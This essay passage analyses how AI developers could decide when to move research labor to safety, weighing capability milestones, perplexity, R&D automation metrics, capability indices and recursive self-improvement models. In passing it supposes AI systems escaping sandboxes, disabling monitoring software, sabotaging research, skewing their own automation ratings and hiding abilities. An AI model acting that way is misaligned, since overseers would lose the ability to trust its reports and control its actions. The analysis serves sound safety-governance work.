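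How long that buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. Elsewhere in its current policy, Anthropic gives a hypothetical example in which effective compute grows 9× in a year, from 3× more computing power and 3× better algorithms. At that pace, a sixfold increase takes log(6)/log(9) of a year, or almost 10 months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81× in a year and the buffer would last just under 5 months.

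Testing intervals use up some of this buffer. Anthropic's policies also called for a comprehensive assessment after each fourfold increase in effective compute. If a model passes the warning level just after one assessment, its effective compute can grow almost fourfold before the next, leaving a buffer of only about 6/4, or 1.5×. At a growth rate of 9× a year, that buffer lasts a little over two months, less than the three months the hypothetical developer needs to respond. Assessments at fixed intervals of a few months, which the policy also included, would reduce this loss, but the buffer must still be much larger than the growth expected between tests.

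In the October 2024 version, Anthropic replaced the 6× figure with a call for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's capabilities. Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be.

Nobody could justify 6× over 4× or 10×, but that uncertainty is a better argument for a large buffer than for leaving its size unspecified, at least when acting early does little harm. A needlessly large buffer is expensive in a requirement that might halt a product launch. It does much less harm in a rule that moves some researchers and agents to safety for a few months, so a developer could keep a rough numerical buffer for labor even if it rejects one for safeguards.

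### Abilities that nobody thought to test

Milestones only cover dangers that somebody has already described. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that developers should track a more general measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (Pachocki, 2026). Lower perplexity means better predictions, and OpenAI reports its logarithm.

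According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, the company saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, which Pachocki said hadn't been obvious in advance. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A trigger set at 0.70 could fire even if no one had correctly predicted the danger.

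Perplexity has large gaps as a measure, and Pachocki himself lists several, as reported in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers use different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Reasoning step by step makes a model drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity also has an unknown floor, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence. A fixed margin of, say, 0.02 would therefore give less and less warning.

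Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can monitor AI behavior well enough, but he set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS points out in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several tracking measures, which seems about right. A fall in perplexity is a good reason to test a model broadly, including for things that no framework lists, but safety researchers can learn little from the number alone about what to work on.

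### Whether weapons are the right cue for alignment work

A developer could correctly identify that a model has reached a milestone and still start the wrong kind of work. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous mainly because of the people who might use it. Access controls, filters, security against theft and better defenses against disease all reduce that danger. Most alignment research doesn't, because a model that faithfully follows instructions would also follow a terrorist's. Except for work on training models to refuse reliably, a milestone in biology is a poor reason to move agents from capability research to alignment.

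Cyber capability is a better cue. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI plans for two dangers, malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model, and the second also applies during internal development. A model that can escape a hardened browser may also be able to escape the sandbox where its developer tests it, or disable the software that monitors it. Hacking also depends on coding, so a model that improves at hacking will often become more useful for AI research. Still, a developer could train a model specifically for security work and reach a cyber threshold without getting much closer to automated research. Anthropic's current policy also has no cyber threshold, so an industry-wide rule based on one would require the company to add one.

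There are two arguments for using automated AI research as the trigger. Anthropic argues that it could speed up AI progress so much that all the threats in its policy would develop very quickly. Automated research also gives a developer the extra labor to reassign. If agents are good at biology but can't yet do useful research, reassigning them to safety achieves little.

The right capability level is hard to set. Anthropic's threshold requires either models that could replace its entire research staff or a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and would probably be met too late for a labor shift. The company acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding requirements, may be sensible.

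Its threshold for misaligned systems in some ways fits alignment work even more closely. A system reaches this threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can act independently and deceive well enough to make serious sabotage plausible. The first two conditions depend on how a company uses its models, so a developer could reach the threshold without releasing anything new, by giving an existing model more authority over the company's research. A team that only tests new models would miss this.

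## Speedup measured in researchers' work

A developer can get more warning than Anthropic's threshold for automated research would give by watching how its own researchers work. Researchers hand coding over to AI, then whole tasks, and eventually some decisions about what to try next, long before AI could replace them. The usual summary measure is productivity uplift, which is how much more research people get done with AI than without it.

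Uplift tends to show up before any change in the pace of AI progress, because research takes time to lead to a better model. An agent that writes an experiment in half the time speeds up a researcher's work immediately. The result still has to hold up in further tests, combine well with other people's ideas and go into a training run, so it affects the next model months later, if at all.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for following this process, ten of which track how far automation has gone. It describes test scores and comparative trials as leading indicators, and warns that many of the other metrics lag because they record automation that has already happened. The remaining timings in the table follow from what each metric counts.

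| Metric | Timing relative to automation | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tests | Before | Most tests cover software engineering, and models soon saturate them |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Before | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Actions agents may take without approval | Possibly before | Managers may grant exceptions or approve without looking |
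| Staff surveys | During | People get used to the help and stop noticing it |
| AI's part in major decisions | During | Staff may understate it to protect their reputations |
| How researchers spend their time | During | Company priorities also change it |
| Compute used by internal agents | During | Customer demand also changes the split |
| Compute's share of research spending | After | Bigger training runs also raise it |
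| Number of researchers | After | Hiring may rise until AI can do the last human tasks |
| Compute needed for a fixed test score | After | Scale and better data also lower it |

A metric that lags automation can still give early warning of faster AI progress, which matters more for a trigger than the automation itself. Lagging metrics are therefore worth having if someone checks them often.

The other four metrics concern oversight: how often a company's monitors catch an AI that testers told to sabotage research, how models behave in misalignment tests, how many defects AI-made work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research. These figures could give a developer good reason to move labor to safety even if its research hadn't sped up.

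### The share of code that AI writes

The simplest signal is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now put AI's share of new code at 75% or more.

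This signal rose very early and now has little room left to rise. A trigger at 50% would have fired at Anthropic by May at the latest. When a trigger at 95% fired would depend on small bookkeeping choices, such as whether a line still counts as Claude's after a person edits it.

The count also doesn't measure whether the code was worth writing. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code as before, but that the real gain in productivity is unclear. Agents can write more code than a task needs, or build tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered to build. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also describes how human review of the code has become the new constraint at Anthropic.

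### The share of tasks that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an attempt to count work rather than code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks. These range from deciding what to research to monitoring training runs and communicating findings. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5:

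- 0: people don't use AI for the task.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient.
- 2: AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- 3: AI "collaborates", doing large chunks under close human direction.
- 4: AI "leads" from a high-level request, while a person supervises.
- 5: AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic applied the scale to its own research by examining internal work records, including Slack messages. The 26% of work that Claude led in August is the share at level 4. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher and that none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

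These figures imply that almost two-thirds of Anthropic's research work is one step below "leads". The index could therefore rise very quickly, and it could also rise if raters applied the scale slightly more generously. Raters can easily disagree about whether a person is closely directing an agent or only supervising it, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A newer Claude might grade the same work differently, so Anthropic could have each new rater regrade a sample of the old records. Bias is harder to rule out. If the index were used to trigger a shift of labor, a misaligned Claude might skew its ratings of how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads. Outside evaluators could grade a random sample by hand and measure how far their grades differ from Claude's.

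The result also depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks. Suppose AI leads 26 of 100 units of work, and agents then do 35 extra units of debugging that nobody would have paid a person to do. In an index weighted by volume, AI's share rises from 26% to 45% (61 of 135 units), although people have handed over none of their existing work.

Two readings are too few for a serious forecast, but they give a rough idea of the lead time. An S-curve through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% about two months after the August reading and 90% about five and a half months after it. On that path, a trigger at 50% would fire less than four months before AI led nearly all the work, and the hypothetical developer from the lead-time example needs three months to respond. If danger arrives around when AI reaches that level, Anthropic has probably already passed a sensible threshold for this index.

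### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI uses a named milestone, the automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it has such a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

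If the intern milestone triggered the shift and serious danger began with the automated researcher, the lead time would be 18 months. The hypothetical developer would do 615 units of safety work in that time, compared with 90 without a shift. But March 2028 is a goal rather than a forecast, and serious danger could come sooner. The intern milestone is also loosely defined, with no required success rate or limit on how much help the system may have. OpenAI set the goal, took the measurements and announced the result.

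Before June, agents at OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 hours of agent time per person per workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock. Running time is a poor measure of work done, because an agent that gets stuck all night adds to the total, while a new model that finishes the same tasks in half the time would lower it.

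OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's compute supply had also grown significantly, which makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

The figures on real tasks are better candidates for a trigger. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the figures probably provide little information about research that is hard to check, including much safety research.

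A developer could, for example, raise safety's share of research labor once agents complete 80% of day-long tasks without help. That measure would be harder to inflate than the amount of code written or the agents' running time, because the agents have to finish something a researcher wanted. But interventions become rarer both when agents improve and when people stop checking their work, so someone would have to inspect a sample of the finished tasks to tell which had happened.

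OpenAI also classified its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of tasks and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because OpenAI counted tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. Monitoring a training run can take thousands of lines, while a suggestion about which experiment to run next may take one sentence. Chan and colleagues' survey of major decisions would better capture AI's influence on planning, because it would ask staff whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change.

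### How people and compute are used

Chan and colleagues also propose measuring how researchers spend their time directly, with software that sorts what is on their screens into activities. A shift from writing code and designing experiments toward instructing agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would also show how many hours people still spend on oversight. But it would miss thinking done away from the computer, and researchers may well object to having it installed.

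OpenAI's post includes some indirect evidence of this kind. Attendance dropped in 2026 at office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in a main channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions moved. Researchers ask for help without thinking about a metric, so this evidence is hard to fake. But asking for help is only a small part of research, and a better manual could also reduce it.

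Compute records are more precise, but a total can hide a shift between models. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and use by other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline and left the total almost unchanged.

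### Staff surveys and trials

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easy, and most companies already survey their staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview, according to the news site gentic.news. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in the title of a response post, as listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that he would radically shorten his timelines if employees really had become four times as productive.

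That doubt is reasonable. Someone who produces four charts instead of one has quadrupled their output, but the last three may hardly matter. METR raised a related problem in its review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. The review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), cites earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

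METR had seen the problem in its own 2025 trial of 16 experienced open-source developers. For each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by about 20%. The tools dated from early 2025 and were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date. The developers' error is still relevant, because they got the direction of the effect wrong on work they had just done themselves.

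Surveys can also understate the speedup. As Chan and colleagues explain, people who are used to AI may expect a larger boost before they call it meaningful. They may also forget to count tasks they no longer think of as their job.

Controlled trials avoid most of this because researchers measure the time or quality of the work instead of asking about it. But they are poorly suited to a trigger. A trial takes months, and a new model may be out by the time it ends. It also usually covers short, separate tasks rather than a whole research project, and it needs people willing to work without AI, who are presumably getting harder to find. METR announced in February 2026 that it was changing the design of its developer experiment. An AI developer might run a small trial every few months to correct its surveys, and use the surveys for more frequent readings.

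Chan and colleagues suggest using surveys to compare uplift between teams, a use that seems underrated. The comparison would test the worry that capability research speeds up before safety research. If AI tripled the output of capability researchers but raised the output of safety researchers by only half, safety work would fall behind by a factor of two. A developer that gave safety 5% of its labor would then have to raise the share to about 9.5% to keep the old balance. A survey error that affects both teams equally would cancel out of the comparison, and the result would indicate how large the shift should be as well as when to make it.

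### Why a large uplift can mean a small speedup

Even an accurate measure of uplift doesn't tell a developer how much faster its research is going as a whole. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If AI does a fraction p of the work s times faster and people do the rest at the old pace, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the human part still takes 20% of the original time and the AI part takes 8%. The whole job takes 28% of the original time, so the speedup is about 3.6 times. Infinitely fast AI would raise the speedup to only 5 times.

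Progress may speed up by less than that, because experiments also need compute. A simple assumption is that the rate of progress grows with the square root of research labor when compute is fixed. A 3.6-fold increase in effective labor then makes progress 1.9 times faster. If compute also doubled, and progress grew with its square root too, progress would be 2.7 times faster. The square root is a convenient guess, and extra labor would help even less if experiments depend more heavily on compute.

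| Share of work AI does | Work, with AI 10× faster | Progress, with AI 10× faster | Work, with AI 100× faster | Progress, with AI 100× faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 1.3× | 2.0× | 1.4× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 1.9× | 4.8× | 2.2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 2.3× | 9.2× | 3.0× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 3.0× | 50× | 7.1× |
| 100% | 10× | 3.2× | 100× | 10× |

In this formula, p is a share of the time the work took before AI, not a share of code. If coding took up 40% of a researcher's time and AI now writes 80% of the code, p is at most about 32%. If AI does that part ten times faster, the work as a whole goes 1.4 times faster and progress is 1.2 times faster. Using 80% for p would wrongly predict nearly double the progress.

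This helps to explain why Anthropic's figures differ so much. Its engineers produce eight times as much code, its research staff estimate that their output is four times as high, and METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. The square root of four is two, so the last two figures could both be right. But they cover different periods, and compute presumably grew as well, so the match may be a coincidence.

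The bottom rows of the table are the most worrying for a trigger, because a small rise in AI's share of the work produces a large rise in speed. With AI 100 times faster, raising its share from 80% to 90% increases the speed of progress from 2.2 times to 3.0, while raising it from 99% to 100% increases the speed from 7.1 times to 10. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do nearly everything in AI research while a single human activity, such as setting the direction, holds back the rest. Automating that activity might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

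A developer should therefore track the slowest human activity separately. gentic.news reports that Anthropic measured how often the best model chose a better next step in a research session than the person did. The figure rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than setting a research agenda, but a rise in this figure may be a better warning than another few percentage points in the share of code written by AI.

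### Comprehension audits and the missing threshold

Bodkin and colleagues identify a more basic gap in all these metrics, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automation but neither has proposed a value at which the figures would trigger limits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest with its High level for self-improvement, which a model reaches when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. That level describes uplift, but OpenAI's September post doesn't tie any of its measurements to it.

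People could dispute any numerical threshold. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one respondent said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. A 50% threshold on Anthropic's index would be clear but arbitrary, while "dangerously automated" describes the actual worry but is impossible to enforce.

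Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people still understand the research. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training recipe. The people responsible for it then explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. Together, they need a deep understanding of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, and good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. The auditors don't expect them to explain the model's internals or the root causes of its behavior, since nobody in the field can do that reliably.

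If the team fails, it stops developing the contribution and any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release and must roll back affected releases.

Some evidence suggests that human understanding of code is declining. Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects, especially for code from automated accounts. They also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, without a significant average gain in efficiency. Review comments are an imperfect proxy for understanding because good code needs fewer of them, and results from people learning a library may not apply to experts supervising agents.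 Still, Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

An audit has a natural pass mark, which a percentage of AI-led work lacks. It also doesn't saturate as models improve, and it would reveal when people intervene less because they have stopped looking. But a failed audit pauses one piece of work without changing how much labor goes to safety. A developer that wanted audits to trigger a labor shift would still have to choose a threshold failure rate, and a small sample would give only a rough estimate of the actual rate. If 2 audits out of 20 failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

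An audit also doesn't directly measure speed. A team could pass every audit by understanding its experiments perfectly, even while the pace of AI progress doubled. A failed audit is a better reason to move people and agents into oversight work, such as building tools that make AI-written code easier to follow, than to expand safety research in general.

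## Speedup measured in the pace of AI progress

A developer can also measure how fast its models improve, regardless of how the research gets done. This measure is closer to what people fear, since lead times depend on the pace of AI progress rather than on how active AI agents are. But the pace changes only after better research has gone into finished models. The measurements are also noisy, and they don't show what caused a change.

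### How a capability index works

A single benchmark can't track the pace for long. Most saturate within years or even months, and a weak model and a fairly strong one may both score 0% on a hard test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which ptd used for the proposed 25% compute commitment, gets around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that each model has a single capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which together determine the score:

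score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 4, a model scores 88% when its capability is half a unit above the difficulty, and 99.8% when it is one and a half units above. At 99.8%, the benchmark can no longer distinguish the model from a better one.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that best reproduced all the scores at once. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, which were released in June 2024 and August 2025.

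The slope of the index is the number of points the best score gains in a year. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores track the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely, so adding a fixed number of points multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor, and a steady slope means exponential growth. At the slope they measured, time horizons grow about 7.6-fold a year and double roughly every four months. If the slope doubled, time horizons would grow about 58-fold a year and double roughly every two months, which would halve any lead time based on them.

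A single capability index does not show how a model's abilities differ across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that goes beyond text. They also think their set of benchmarks probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. A company that trained its models mainly on those subjects could raise the index faster without speeding up overall progress.

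### The speedup of 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year. When Epoch AI analyzed both types together, it found that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15.

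Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a speedup in three of four measures of AI ability, around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. This speedup is the closest thing to a doubling on record, and automated research doesn't seem to have caused it. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, had no visible speedup, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

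A trigger that required only a doubled slope would have nearly fired over this change in training methods. Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on the historical data and measured a 1.95× speedup, just under their threshold of 2×. Whether firing would have been a false alarm depends on what the trigger is for. Automation wasn't increasing rapidly, but lead times had become much shorter.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

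Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. Its models could meet the threshold by being able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. They could also meet it through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which several things must be true:

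- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate that it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The new rate is also double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
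- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The word "expects" could make the threshold much more useful as a warning, because Anthropic could declare it met based on a forecast, perhaps from its measurements of researchers' work, before any index had moved. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement, and the policy doesn't specify how confident Anthropic would have to be.

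Doubling the rate of AI progress means fitting two normal years of it into one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would then grow 81× (9 × 9) in a year instead of 9×.

Automated research can improve algorithms much sooner than it can supply more chips. If computing power still grew at its normal 3×, algorithms would have to improve 27×, equal to three years of normal algorithmic progress. If progress grows with the square root of research labor, as in the earlier table on AI's share of the work, tripling that pace takes nine times as much effective labor. Anthropic likewise warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

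Reaching the threshold triggers the security projects, development logs, alignment assessments and outside reviews already listed among the safeguards. AI systems would search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models, and the alignment assessments would include examining Claude's internals. Anthropic also plans to build an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than the outside participants in its bug bounty program. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched the security projects, so some of this work has started early.

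Crossing the threshold could also lead to a pause. If Anthropic had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development and deployment as needed until it could make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. None of these plans specifies a share of research labor or compute for safety.

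### When AI only keeps the pace steady

Suppose that growth in computing power slows, so that progress without AI's help falls from 15 index points a year to 5, while AI contributes another 10. The index still rises by 15 points a year, although progress is now three times as fast as it would be without AI. This is the counterfactual problem, which arises because the effect of automation is the difference between the actual pace and the pace without AI, which nobody can observe.

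Under Anthropic's Version 3.4, the acceleration part of the threshold isn't met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The stated reason is that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and the trend may well continue instead of accelerating as long as other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution.

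This choice has the advantage that people can measure the actual pace of progress. An estimate of progress without AI would depend on the same staff surveys and trials that have proved hard to interpret, and a company could reach almost any answer it liked. The actual pace also determines the lead time. If capabilities rise by 15 points a year, they become dangerous on the same date whether people or AI systems did the research.

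The offset may not last. If AI's contribution in the example doubles every year and the rest stays at 5 points, the index will take another 16 months to reach 30 points a year. By then AI will account for 25 of the 30 points, or 83% of progress. Anthropic could notice AI's growing contribution earlier and expect a doubling, but only by making the kind of estimate its rule mostly avoids.

The case that Anthropic excludes looks like a good reason to move labor to safety. If AI systems produce two-thirds of all progress, they can do useful research, so the developer has plenty of labor to reassign. If they are misaligned, they also have many chances to sabotage the work, regardless of how fast the index is rising. Anthropic's choice makes more sense for a threshold that might halt development than for one that moves agents from one kind of research to another.

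Requiring that automation caused the doubling has a similar problem. If the pace doubles because a developer bought far more chips, lead times still halve, and safety researchers need extra labor just as much. Working out the cause also takes time. A labor trigger could therefore fire on any doubling and leave the question of cause to the people who decide how long the shift should last.

### How long a doubling takes to notice

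Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year and the pace then doubles to 30. The gap between the best score and the old trend grows by 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month. If the developer ignores gaps smaller than 4 points because scores are noisy, it will take 3.2 months to notice the doubling. With a margin of 8 points, it would take 6.4 months.

The 4-point margin is invented, but it is about the right size. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the scores of the best recent models extend roughly 3 points to either side. Epoch AI also publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, and its upper end was 5 points above the trend line on June 9, 2026, the last date in the fit. If the pace had doubled that day, models exactly on the faster path would still have scored within the interval for about five months, partly because the interval widens over time.

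Even then, someone would have to release a model at the right time. In the 21 months up to June 9, a new record came every 53 days on average, but one gap lasted 104 days. When Epoch AI downloaded its data on September 1, the record from June still stood and was almost 3 points below the trend line. Later that month GPT-6 Astra was available, and ptd's figure of 169 put it almost 4 points above the line. Both scores are within the normal range, but anyone who estimated the pace from the latest record would have seen a slowdown and then a speedup within weeks.

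Ho and colleagues tested detection on simulated data, where they knew when the speedup had begun. Their method fits a line with one bend and compares the slopes before and after it. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling within two to three months if all models sped up. When they raised the noise from half the normal level to four times that level, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, as might happen if one or two companies automated their research first.

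This speed comes with many false alarms. In simulations with no speedup, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time under some conditions. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

A signal this unreliable may still be good enough to justify shifting labor. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the pace has doubled, and that the method never misses a doubling. After an alarm, the chance rises to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.38), or about 7.5%. Few people would stop developing AI over a 7.5% chance. But if a doubled pace means that danger is near, it is above the 5% at which shifting labor was worthwhile in the earlier example, where a missed trigger was 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

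### Where the readings stand

Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models is a straight line that fits the records from September 2024 to June 2026 well, so there is no clear sign of a second speedup since 2024. An acceleration that began this summer might not be visible yet, though.

Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of its threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It doesn't appear to have declared the current threshold met. METR found in October that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before, but that alone doesn't meet the threshold, because Anthropic doesn't simply compare the pace with the previous year's.

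Anthropic's actual baseline could become a problem because the company has to decide which period counts as free of significant AI contributions. If that includes most of the time since September 2024, a doubling on Epoch AI's index would mean about 28 points a year. If only the period before reasoning models counts, a doubling would mean 12 to 16 points a year, a range that already includes the present pace. Anthropic also doesn't commit to a particular index, so choosing a different one could change the answer.

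Economists and AI researchers have tried to work out whether a speedup would sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the same kind of feedback loop as Eth and Davidson. They describe each link in it by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. With the number of people and chips fixed, progress accelerates if

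a + b × c > 1

Here a is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of algorithms on capability. If ideas get harder to find, a is below 1. With invented values of a = 0.4, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the total a + bc is 0.8 and growth gradually slows. If AI became more useful in research and b rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up.

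Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived. At 14 points a year, 9% a point compounds to 3.3 times the productivity after a year, while 15% would give 7.1 times. They conclude that such an acceleration probably isn't under way, but that the increase per point has been growing and might reach the threshold soon.

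The 9% figure depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be much too high or much too low. The effects in the formula can also change. A shortage of human judgment, data or compute for experiments could weaken the loop, so an acceleration might begin and then stop. A developer could still track the gain per point and act when it reached, say, 12%, which might be before the loop could sustain itself. Companies publish few figures that would let an outsider calculate this gain. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to share how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

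The slope of an index can't replace this kind of measurement. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = (research gain from better AI × share of that gain that reaches the next system) / rate at which progress gets harder

When R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one, but when R is only slightly above 1, the growth is too slow to notice. In a hypothetical case where a year of progress makes further progress 2.7 times harder and each gain takes six months to improve research, an extra gain takes more than ten years to double at R = 1.1 and a little over two years at R = 1.5.

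As Burtsev points out, rapid progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI improvement is feeding on itself. More people or chips can make progress fast while R is below 1, and R can be above 1 for some time before the index bends. Several companies could also push the industry's R above 1 by learning from one another, even if none would get there alone, and a developer that studied only its own research would miss this.

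### What a late signal is good for

In the earlier example, progress doubles in speed when the danger is two doublings away, and the danger arrives 4 months later. A developer that needs 3.2 months to notice the faster pace and 3 months to respond is more than two months too late. To get 4 months of work out of the extra labor, it would need the speedup to begin about 10 months before the danger arrives. At two months per doubling, that is about five doublings earlier, when the capability is about 1/32 of the dangerous level.

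The real delay is probably longer than 3.2 months, because that figure starts when models begin improving faster, and better research takes months to reach a released model. A developer can recover some of that time by scoring its unreleased models. But a doubled pace would not work as the only trigger for a labor shift unless the danger were still very far away when the speedup began.

The pace is much more useful for adjusting other triggers. In the same example, where the doubling time is 4 months, a capability trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level gives 8 months of lead time. If the doubling time falls to 2 months, the developer would have to lower the trigger to a sixteenth of that level to keep the same lead time. It could make this change after a tentative reading, well before it could prove that the pace had doubled.

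An index can also help correct measurements of researchers' work. If staff report ever larger gains from AI while the index's slope stays at 14 points a year, they may be overestimating the gains, or AI may be offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. Both explanations are worth investigating before the developer ends a shift that those reports triggered. Outsiders can make the same comparison because they can calculate the slope from public benchmark scores.

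## Calendar dates

A developer that doesn't trust any of these measurements could pick a date instead. The share of research labor spent on safety would then rise on set dates regardless of test results, for example from 5% to 40% on January 1, 2029. Nobody would have to elicit a model's best performance or decide how to score cheating, and a model couldn't delay the shift by hiding its abilities.

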